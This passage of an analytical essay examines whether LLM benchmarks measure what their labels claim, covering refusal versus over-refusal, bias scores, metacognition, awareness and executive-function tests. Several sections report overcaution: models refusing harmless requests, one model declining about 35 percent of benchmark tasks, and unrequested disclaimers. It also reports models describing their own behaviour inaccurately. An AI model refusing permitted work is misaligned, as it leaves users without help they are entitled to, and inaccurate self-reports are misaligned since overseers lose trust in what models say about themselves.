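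Signal detection theory provides a more direct way to look for two dimensions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use it to distinguish how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability, d′) from how readily it refuses (its criterion, c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.90) is 1.28. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

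Suppose model A refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 98 percent and 30 percent. Model A has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0, and model B has a d′ of 2.58 and a c of −.76. Model B gets a better refusal score and a worse over-refusal score, yet the two models are almost equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt and found that the models differed greatly in both discriminability and criterion. The prompts mostly changed the criterion. Prompt type explained 29 percent of the variation in criterion that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8 percent for discriminability. Every model refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering.

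The estimates for the three proprietary models are rough, because each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests. The calculation also counts offering a safe alternative to a harmful request as a failure to refuse, which can make a careful model look worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than it is.

A model's refusal and over-refusal scores both depend on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and on how readily it refuses in general. The correlation between the scores therefore depends on which of these varies more among the models tested. If the models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, those that refuse more harmful requests will also refuse more harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in 32 models, with a correlation of .89 between the two refusal rates. Its harmless prompts were ones that several leading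 models had already refused, which probably made the test especially sensitive to readiness to refuse.

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−.03) between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful answers, and concluded that the two failures are largely independent. That conclusion depends heavily on one Indian model, Airavata, which refused 40.7 percent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but still gave harmful answers to 11.7 percent of the toxic ones. In the published OR-Bench scores, removing Airavata changes the correlation from about −.02 to −.38, which suggests a moderate trade-off.

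Some models largely avoid this trade-off, though. In the same data, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80 percent of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16 percent of toxic ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) also reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. Differences in how readily models refuse cannot alone explain why some do well on both measures.

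Experiments within a single model more directly show the effect of its readiness to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that strengthening internal signals associated with refusal made the tested models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

How readily a model refuses tasks can also affect its capability scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and handed them to an older model. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

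### Score format

Campbell and Fiske warned that tests can correlate because they share a method. Bias benchmarks are a good place to check for this because several report separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, BBQ's gender score should correlate more with DecodingTrust's gender score than with BBQ's own race score. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. On average, the correlation between scores from the same benchmark for different groups was .72 higher than the correlation between scores from different benchmarks for the same group.

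Desai and colleagues also compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free responses that must match a reference answer, and free responses that a language model grades. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a format. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of .275 against .138 for label. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and the one for label fell to −.058.

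These coefficients do not cleanly separate format from label. Language models grade nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so two benchmarks share a grading method almost exactly when both or neither test refusal. The coefficient of .526 could mean that language-model grading affects the rankings, or that declining harmful requests differs from solving problems. Desai and colleagues got the same result after changing the grader on four benchmarks, which makes it unlikely that a quirk of one grader explains the result but does not resolve this ambiguity.

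A multiple-choice task from SG-Bench is the exception among the refusal benchmarks. Its rankings are more like those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than those of other refusal benchmarks, which suggests that format matters. But this is a single case, and the difference could also come from the task itself, since choosing the safer of two options is not the same as declining a request.

A better test gives the same questions in two formats. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) did this with one day's news questions and compared 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots ranked in the same order under multiple choice and free response, although multiple choice may have inflated their accuracy.

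Question format made far more difference when models described themselves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) measured the same traits with direct statements and with scenarios, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (average correlation −.067). Format may matter most when questions have no checkable answer, in which case it would affect some safety tests more than knowledge tests.

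### What does BBQ accuracy measure?

In a typical item from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), new members of a book club meet two organisers, one aged 78 and the other 22. The question is who was forgetful. The options are the two organisers and an answer meaning "unknown", which is correct because the text gives no evidence either way. A longer version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer.

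A model that relies on a stereotype about age would choose the 78-year-old both times. But a model might also make these mistakes because it fails to detect that information is missing or misidentifies who forgot the names. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

*KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of the benchmark, shows how misleading this can be. A model that guesses at random gets a third of the answers right and has a bias score of zero. A model that always gives the stereotyped answer gets none of the short versions right and half of the longer ones. Desai and colleagues average accuracy over the two versions, so the first model would score .33 and the second .25. A reader could not tell from these scores alone that the first model is unbiased and the second is as biased as possible.

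BBQ also has a separate bias score, which accounts for whether a model's answers follow the stereotype. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which describes a Filipino version, explains that accuracy alone is not enough because low accuracy on the longer items does not necessarily indicate bias.

Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy belongs with reasoning. Their relabelling statistic is BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, minus its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The statistic was .15, with a 95 percent interval from .07 to .23, so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks.

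There is a similar mismatch for DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as education, race and gender. Its scores correlate more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a statistic of .14. The correlation with knowledge is negative, possibly because models with more knowledge of historical inequality make predictions that differ more between groups. By contrast, the over-refusal score from OR-Bench fitted its own label much better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with statistics between −.62 and −.52.

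This is good evidence against treating BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning specifically. Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that BBQ accuracy could correlate more strongly with many other groups of benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks also rank models similarly, so BBQ accuracy may reflect general ability. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component from the scores in future work, which would help show whether BBQ accuracy is specifically linked to reasoning.

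Developers often report only the accuracy score. In the releases that Desai and colleagues reviewed, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy can improve because a model follows the text better, even if it relies on stereotypes just as much when it makes a mistake.

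## Is metacognition in models one ability, and is it distinct from accuracy?

A metacognition score can have the same flaw as BBQ accuracy. It may rise because a model answers more questions correctly, even if it has become no better at judging which of its answers are right. Metacognition also covers knowledge, monitoring and control, as in DeepMind's taxonomy. If a model often gets chemistry questions wrong, knowledge means being able to tell a user so, monitoring means being less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and control means withholding or rechecking answers it doubts.

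A model could have metacognitive knowledge, monitoring or control without the other two. It might call itself weak at chemistry because its training data described language models that way, yet report 95 percent confidence in every chemistry answer. Another model might give accurate confidence ratings but still answer every question, even when its confidence is low. Evaluators usually measure knowledge with questionnaires, monitoring with confidence ratings, and control with an option to decline. If metacognition is one ability, these measures should agree.

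### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

Many evaluators score monitoring by calibration, which asks whether answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence. It then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin b by its number of answers n:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

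An ECE of zero is perfect, but a model can get it even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes a hypothetical model that reports 90 percent confidence every time and gets 90 percent of questions right, so its ECE is zero. A second model gets 80 percent right, with 95 percent confidence in every right answer and 60 percent in every wrong one. Its ECE is .16, which is worse, but a user could tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

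Type-2 AUROC measures this second quality, discrimination. It is the probability that a model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. ("Type 1" refers to answering the question and "type 2" to judging the answer.) Cacioli's first model scores .5, which is chance, and the second scores 1.

A change in accuracy can move ECE a long way while discrimination stays fixed. Suppose a model uses only two levels of confidence, 90 and 60 percent. It gives the higher level to 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, on both an easy and a hard set of 100 questions:

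| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 50 |
| Right at 90% confidence | 64 of 72 (89%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Right at 60% confidence | 16 of 28 (57%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| ECE | .016 | .28 |
| Type-2 AUROC | .70 | .70 |

The AUROC is (.80 × .60) + ½(.80 × .40 + .20 × .60) = .70 in both columns. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would conclude that the model's metacognition is much worse on hard questions.

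Type-2 AUROC does not take into account the proportion of right answers, but it can still depend on first-order ability. Suppose a model judges statements true or false, and its confidence is the strength of its evidence. Under standard signal detection assumptions, an unbiased model with a d′ of 1 is right 69 percent of the time and has a type-2 AUROC of about .66. With a d′ of 2, it is right 84 percent of the time and its AUROC is about .80. The more able model appears to have better metacognition, even though both make full use of their evidence.

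Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that a judge with ideal monitoring would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 for both of these judges. A model with a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of only .66 would have a meta-d′ of about 1 and an M-ratio of .5. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this approach whenever possible, but notes that recent work has challenged the view that the M-ratio is fully independent of task ability and of a general tendency toward high or low confidence.

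Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two alternatives, which open-ended questions do not provide. Cacioli used it on trivia questions in an early version of the paper but later withdrew the results, because forcing the data into a two-choice form keeps the M-ratio close to 1 regardless of the model's behavior. The replacement measure is the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It is 0 if confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right and 1 if confidence is enough to tell right answers from wrong ones with certainty.

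### Can monitoring change while accuracy stays the same?

Cacioli applied this measure to four small open models, treating the probabilities each model assigned to the words of its answers as its confidence. The least accurate model, Llama-3-8B-Base, had the most informative confidence (.300), while the most accurate, Gemma-2, had the least informative (.151). Llama-3-8B-Base answered 47.8 percent of one set of trivia questions correctly, and Gemma-2 answered 62.7 percent.

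The evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and metacognitive information is weak. Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking, but Cacioli then found that the automatic marking had missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's, because it failed when the right answer was inside a longer sentence. After a partial fix, the rank correlation between the two measures weakened from −1.00 to −.80, and on a second question set it was zero. With four models, random rankings would produce a correlation of at least .80, positive or negative, a third of the time. The correction also shows that errors in marking answers can carry over into a metacognition score.

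Comparisons within a model are more convincing. When Cacioli raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, accuracy fell but metacognitive information barely changed in three of the four models.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) improved monitoring while barely changing accuracy. They sampled many answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. They used this frequency to calculate a target confidence for each answer, then trained the models to report it. On new questions from the training domains, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by .17 on average and its ECE fell by .57, while its accuracy changed by only .01. On GSM8K, its AUROC rose from .53, barely above chance, to .76.

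This is good evidence that reporting confidence well and answering well are separable, in that training can improve one without the other. They may not vary independently across released models, though, because developers may improve both together, or damage one while improving the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training rewards confident responses.

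### Confidence, token probabilities and abstention

A model's confidence can be measured from the confidence it states or from the probability it assigns to its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared these two measures in four models on 1,000 four-choice factual questions. They correlated at only about .3 to .4.

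They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. Each measure helped predict when a model would decline, even after accounting for the other. So the models use something like confidence to control their behaviour, though not very efficiently. GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7 percent on the full set to 69.1 percent on those it answered. With perfect monitoring, it could have declined the same number and got all the rest right.

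Control also depends on how readily a model declines to answer, which is separate from monitoring and resembles the readiness to refuse that complicates refusal scores. The four models declined between 27 and 82 percent of the questions. In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. At 80 percent confidence, GPT-4o should have answered under any lower threshold, but it declined about half the time when the threshold was 46 percent. An evaluator who counted only abstentions might mistake this caution for poor monitoring.

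Kumaran and colleagues also added a pattern of internal activity associated with high or low confidence to one model, Gemma 3 27B. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5 percent at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0 percent at the strongest high-confidence setting. The pattern probably includes some readiness to decline as well as confidence in the answer, because they found it by comparing questions on the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining.

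In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model chose whether to show its answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of .16 AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

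The gap could arise even if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model that declines whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off makes choices that its confidence predicts perfectly. To test this, Kumaran took the four models that answered without reasoning first and removed from their stated confidence whatever it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of .64, but its median for correctness was .49, which is about chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to include a willingness to stand by an answer regardless of the evidence for it.

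Token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence in the models that answered directly, but in those that reasoned first, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of reasoning, and the probability of the final answer captures little of it.

The response scale also affects confidence ratings. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, Gemma 4 answered 100 on more than 98 percent of MMLU-Pro questions, which leaves almost no variation to analyse. Its ratings varied more on a ten-step verbal scale. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes similar effects of scale design across leading models. Two confidence tests may therefore disagree because their scales differ, which is a method effect.

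All these comparisons are between questions within a single model. They show that an evaluator cannot substitute one confidence measure for another, but not whether models that do well on one also do well on the others. Cacioli's battery did compare models, but its correlation of .17 between two aspects of metacognition is too imprecise to answer that question.

### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

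Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would assign to the correct option (*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, September 2026). Before training, the models' stated estimates were almost unrelated to this probability (r = .04). After training, the correlation was .73 on held-out topics. Part of the improvement may come from a change in measurement, because Yax and colleagues read the later estimates from the models' internal activity instead of asking for them.

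They then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one option over the others. Consistency is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if it is spread evenly. If a model gives one of four options a probability of .97 and each of the others .01, its consistency is .88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy, the probability it gives the correct option, is .97 if the favoured option is right and .01 if it is wrong. Only confident mistakes like the second case clearly show whether a model's trained confidence tracks accuracy or consistency.

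In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained confidence correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on arithmetic questions close to the training data (r = .99, against .84 for consistency). On medical topics left out of the training, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (.94, against .81 for accuracy), and it gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose the wrong answer. Across all ten models, confidence shifted from following accuracy toward following consistency as questions became less similar to the training data.

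Yax and colleagues interpret these as two forms of metacognition. A model can detect its own consistency on any question, but it learns its accuracy only for topics on which it has been given its results, much as an outside observer would. The comparison fits because the trained networks could no longer answer questions and were predicting the performance of their original versions.

The result also makes metacognition harder to separate from accuracy. If a model bases its confidence on how consistently it gives an answer, its confidence is reliable only to the extent that its consistent answers are true. Teaching it more facts would improve its type-2 AUROC without changing how it monitors itself. The training by Steyvers and colleagues also relied on consistency, so the models in that study may still be confident in errors they make every time, even though their confidence improved overall.

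Steyvers and colleagues tested whether training a model on one confidence task improves its performance on another. Some models learned to report a number for each answer, and others learned to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Neither kind of training reliably improved performance on the other task, while training on both produced broader gains. If both tasks relied on a single ability to judge one's own knowledge, transfer should be easier. But the training may mostly have taught each model one format for expressing a signal it already had, so the failure to transfer is only modest evidence for two abilities.

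### Do models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour?

Questionnaires are the most direct way to test how accurately a model describes its own behaviour, and models have done poorly on this so far. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used 300 items about behaviours specific to language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each model every item 30 times. The five traits it found had reliabilities of at least .93, but the self-ratings correlated at only .09 on average with people's ratings of the same models' answers to ordinary requests.

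Poor human ratings cannot explain this result. Human ratings correlated .51 on average with ratings by other language models, so observers could see consistent differences between models. Observers agreed most about guardedness (how cautious a model is), but models' self-reported guardedness correlated −.14 with the human ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

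Verbosity was a partial exception at .40, but with 25 models the interval around that figure includes zero. The average was .09, with an upper limit of .18, which rules out even moderate agreement overall. The questions were about habits rather than factual knowledge, so a model might still know which subjects it is weak in. But a reliable questionnaire score isn't evidence of accurate self-knowledge.

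### AwarenessBench

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine several of these measures in a much broader test. They gave 18 models 14,381 items covering 15 functions in four dimensions: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Each model's total is the average of its four dimension scores. They conclude that awareness is a capability distinct from language modelling and reasoning.

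Li and colleagues' main evidence is that models with similar general scores can differ greatly in awareness. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B have nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but the paper reports that their awareness totals differ by 24.2. This cannot be a difference in points, because the totals of all 18 models span only 20.3 points, from 45.8 to 66.1. It might be a percentage, since a model 24.2 percent below R1's score of 64.2 would score 48.7, which is within the range. On the 11 functions also tested on people, the published scores put the two models 17.0 points apart.

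The gap is large, but it is the largest that Li and colleagues could find, and one pair of models is weak evidence of separability. If awareness is distinct, its functions should correlate more with each other than with general ability. Instead, the correlations between functions range from −.70 to .91, and two functions correlate negatively with the total. These are meta-monitoring, in which a model solves a problem and lists the conditions it used, and self-image, which measures whether a model gives the same answer each time to questions such as its favourite ice cream flavour.

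The scoring may partly explain the negative result for meta-monitoring. Li and colleagues count only problems that the model solved, so a weak model is probably scored on easier problems than a strong one. Self-image is also an odd measure of awareness, since a model that always replied "vanilla" would score well on it without any self-awareness.

**What the spreads imply.** Li and colleagues also point out that scores vary more within dimensions, with standard deviations from 6.8 to 9.6, than in the total, where the figure is 6.5. They take this as a sign that no single dimension dominates. Averaging scores that are not perfectly correlated always reduces the spread, and the size of the reduction indicates how strongly they correlate. If four dimensions have the same standard deviation σ and an average correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + 3r)/4. With a standard deviation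 of 6.5 for the total:

r = (4 × 6.5²/σ² − 1) / 3

The midpoint of the reported range, 8.2, gives r = .50. The estimate is very sensitive to this choice, since 6.8 would give .88 and 9.6 would give .28. But at least one dimension must have each of those extreme values, which narrows r to between about .37 and .67. The dimensions therefore have a good deal in common, but the spreads alone can't show how much of that is general ability.

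We can calculate the correlations between the four dimensions more directly from the published scores on the 11 functions. Metacognition correlates at .15 with self-awareness, .29 with social awareness and .31 with situational awareness. The other three dimensions correlate with each other at .45 to .74, and all six correlations average about .42. Metacognition looks the most separate, but with 18 models the 95 percent interval around .15 runs from −.34 to .58, even if we treat every model as independent.

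AwarenessBench's metacognition score is the average of three functions: meta-monitoring, a calibration score and a questionnaire. The calibration score, 1 − ECE, can change with accuracy alone, although Li and colleagues call it "entirely independent of correctness". In the example with the easy and hard question sets, the model's score would fall from 98.4 to 72.0 on their 100-point scale only because it answered fewer questions correctly. The questionnaire treats a higher self-rating as better metacognition, which is hard to defend when models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour so poorly.

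Li and colleagues place a closely related test, knowledge boundary, under self-awareness. It uses the same 453 difficult questions as the calibration test, and the model must answer yes or no to whether it can solve each one. The score is the percentage of questions on which this prediction matches the result. Without any self-knowledge, a model that gets 30 percent of the questions right would score 70 by always answering no and 30 by always answering yes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) handles this better by reporting how often a model answers yes separately from a type-2 d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

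Knowledge boundary is the only self-awareness test among the 11 functions, so the correlation of .15 is between that one test and the metacognition average. The test would itself count as metacognition in DeepMind's taxonomy. It correlates much more strongly with social awareness (.74), which would be surprising if it measured only self-knowledge, but not if scores depend partly on how many questions a model answers correctly.

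### Is metacognitive skill general across tasks?

Psychologists have also asked whether metacognition is one ability in people. Mazancieux and colleagues (2020) compared how efficiently people judged their own answers in tasks of memory, perception and executive function, and found that this efficiency correlated across tasks. That suggests the ability is partly general, though it may also differ between domains.

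*Metacognition in LLMs* separates the question of whether models have one internal monitoring mechanism or several from the question of whether their metacognitive efficiency is consistent across domains. The survey cites Cacioli's work as early evidence that efficiency depends on the domain.

The trivia results support this only in a limited sense. Confidence was least informative about science and technology in all four models, but that may only mean that the subject is harder to judge. To show that the skills are separate, researchers would need to find that models that monitor themselves well in history often do so poorly in science, and that the difference persists when the test is repeated.

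## Is executive function in models one ability or several?

In people, executive function is partly one ability and partly several. The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 study in which Akira Miyake and colleagues gave college students nine tasks, as *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes. Three tasks required inhibition (stopping an automatic response), three required shifting (switching between two tasks) and three required updating (replacing outdated items in working memory). They estimated a latent factor for each function and compared the factors instead of the individual tasks. The factors shared a moderate amount of variance, according to *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions*, but their correlations were significantly below 1. Psychologists call this pattern "unity and diversity".

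A reanalysis of the same data added a common factor that could influence all nine tasks. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* reports that updating and shifting still made separate contributions but inhibition did not. Inhibition tasks therefore seem to measure mostly the common factor. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood* describes this structure as well replicated, in samples as young as middle childhood, and interprets the common factor as the ability to form goals, hold on to them and act on them despite distraction.

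DeepMind's taxonomy divides executive functions more finely, listing inhibitory control and conflict resolution as two abilities, although in the human data inhibition does not even separate from the common factor. Executive functions might still divide differently in models than in people, but that claim would need evidence.

### Why one task is not enough

No task measures an executive function alone. The Stroop task also requires reading, colour vision and memory for the instructions, and the magnitude questions that Cacioli scored as executive function require understanding decimals. Psychologists call this task impurity. Miyake addressed it by using three tasks for each function and keeping only what they had in common.

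The nine tasks had loadings between .40 and .71 on their factors, so each function explained between 16 and 50 percent of the variation in a task (.40² and .71²). The rest was noise or other demands. Two tasks of the same function with loadings of .40 and .71 would correlate at only .28 (.40 × .71). An evaluator with one Stroop test and one card-sorting test could not tell whether a correlation that low came from separate functions or from impure tasks.

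The benchmark by zxsimon won the executive functions track of the Kaggle contest, but that does not show which of DeepMind's six executive functions it isolates. A designer could test this with a control version that keeps the rules, the reading and the memory load but removes, for example, the need to switch.

Executive tasks have another weakness, which Hedge, Powell and Sumner named the reliability paradox in 2018. Experimenters prefer tasks that affect nearly everyone in the same way, because the effect is then easy to detect. But a task can rank people only if they differ. Suppose that mismatched colours slow people down by 100 milliseconds on average, that the true slowdown has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds across people, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 20. Then:

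Reliability = 15² / (15² + 20²) = 225 / 625 = .36

With 50 people, the average slowdown would be about 28 standard errors above zero, so the effect would be clear. But two such tasks would correlate at only .36 even if they measured the same ability. Subtracting one condition from another makes scores less reliable, because it removes stable differences in general speed but keeps the measurement error from both conditions.

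AI models usually differ from one another much more than college students do, which is probably why most CogBattery tasks had high reliability. Reliability can still be low when evaluators compare only leading models with similar scores. Single runs can also mislead. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged .41 over three identical runs of the easy image version of a spatial memory test, with a standard deviation of .38.

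### Large memories and weak control

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with good working memory also have good control. They gave six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, five memory tasks and two control tasks, using 30 variations of the prompt. The memory tasks included operation span, in which the model checks sums while remembering numbers, and reading span, in which it judges sentences while remembering words. The control tasks were the flanker task and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the flanker task, the model responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the others. In the card sorting test, it works out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and has to adapt when the rule changes without warning.

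| Task | Accuracy of the six models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | .99–1.00 | .00 |
| Reversing 15 digits | .00–.83 | .00 |
| Operation span | .92–.99 | .53 |
| Reading span | .66–.98 | .48 |
| 3-back | .67–.85 | .75 |
| Flanker, conflicting letters | .40–.60 | .93–.96 |
| Card sorting, basic prompt | .12–.32 | .77 |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models' large memories do not give them good control, and that weak control limits their intelligence. The models' scores on memory and control tasks do differ strikingly, but a gap alone is not evidence that the two abilities are separable.

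The paper reports no human-like correlation between memory and control and gives no figure for it, but we can estimate one from the published scores. Reversing digits is the memory task that best distinguishes the six models, and it correlates with card sorting at .32 under the basic prompt and .74 under a prompt that explains a strategy. With six models, the 95 percent interval around .74 runs from −.17 to .97, so the data are compatible with both no relation and a very strong one. Operation span and reading span are less useful because five of the six models scored above .90 on both.

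Scores on the memory tasks are not very consistent with each other either. Qwen2-7B had the best 3-back score of the six models but reversed none of the 15-digit lists correctly.

The card-sorting scores also probably do not measure shifting. Each rule applies for about a third of the test, so a model that always sorted by colour would be right about a third of the time. None of the six models did better than that with the basic prompt. People who struggle with the test often keep using the old rule, but such errors made up only 2 to 9 percent of the models' responses, while other errors made up 60 to 81 percent. The low scores therefore show that the models failed to infer rules from feedback. They are weak evidence about flexibility, because a model that never learns the first rule cannot have trouble abandoning it.

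The flanker result has a similar problem. The task allows two responses, so guessing would score .50, about what the models achieved on conflicting strings. They may have been unable to ignore the neighbouring letters, as de Langis and colleagues suggest, or they may have misjudged which letter was in the middle. On matching strings every letter calls for the same response, so that mistake would not affect the score. One model's written reasoning raised the possibility that "middle" meant the third letter instead of the exact centre. Strings whose outer letters call for no response would help distinguish these explanations, because they require a model to find the middle without any conflict.

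Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy on conflicting strings from .471 to .910 for a Llama model and from .638 to .985 for a Qwen model. It helped much less with card sorting, which could mean that the two tasks depend on different abilities. However, card sorting takes place over a conversation of 102 cards, and all six original models became less accurate as it went on, so the length of the conversation alone might explain why reasoning helped less.

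### Did the model understand the task?

An earlier study concluded that GPT-3.5 has a working memory limit of about three items, because its n-back scores dropped sharply between 1-back and 3-back. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, offer a different explanation. They used the same sequences of 24 letters and had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one. This is much more informative than an answer of "identical" or "different", because only 8 of the 24 letters match, so a model that always answered "different" would be right 67 percent of the time without remembering anything.

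The models failed in different ways. When told to compare each letter with the one two places back (2-back), Qwen 1.5 14B compared it with the previous letter almost every time, so it was correctly performing 1-back instead. Even with short practice sequences and immediate corrections, it never got two answers in a row right. Gemma 2 27B began with the correct task but had drifted toward 1-back by about halfway through. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99 percent of the time on 2-back, 93 percent on 3-back, and still 57 percent on 10-back. Its 10-back score was 72 percent after worked examples of every easier version.

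Hu and Lewis measured which letters the models named and the probabilities they assigned to the alternatives. The weakest model appears to have misunderstood the instructions, a convincing inference because its errors fit a different task so closely. Gemma's drift is harder to classify. When Hu and Lewis filled its history with 1-back answers, it became more likely to continue with 1-back, so its own mistakes probably caused the drift. Gemma therefore failed to keep to a goal, an ability that DeepMind's taxonomy counts as an executive function. The n-back test may have detected an executive weakness in Gemma rather than the memory limit it is supposed to measure.

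Instructions made an even larger difference in a test of AI agents. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave four models three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and which one changed without warning. Ye calculated the share of calls that went to the reliable group after each change and multiplied these shares.

An agent can adapt and still score low on this measure. An agent that always calls the reliable group and one other has a share of .50 after each change and scores .25 over two changes, even if it completes every task. GPT-5.5 behaved somewhat like this. Its average score was .14, but it still completed the task on 87 percent of turns after a change to a group that had never worked before.

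Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to .86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from .38 to .74. GPT-5.5 could evidently switch when told how, so its original score reflected its choice of strategy more than its ability. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite barely improved, to .15 and .32, which is better evidence of real difficulty with switching. But the instruction also changes the test, because the agent no longer has to discover the strategy.

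### Long Stroop lists

In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026), Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name the colour of each word in images of up to 40 words. When words and colours did not match, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91 percent on lists of five words to 57 percent on ten and 15 percent on 40, according to the PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude's accuracy was stable up to 20 words and fell to 24 percent at 40. On lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped to nearly zero.

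The control conditions make this a stronger study of inhibition than the flanker experiment. The models read the words almost perfectly and remained excellent at naming colours that matched the words, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. They were also nearly perfect at naming the colours of rows of X's, Patel told Dolan (2026) in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. Poor colour vision therefore cannot explain the collapse. The words' meanings interfered with naming their colours, and the interference grew as the lists got longer.

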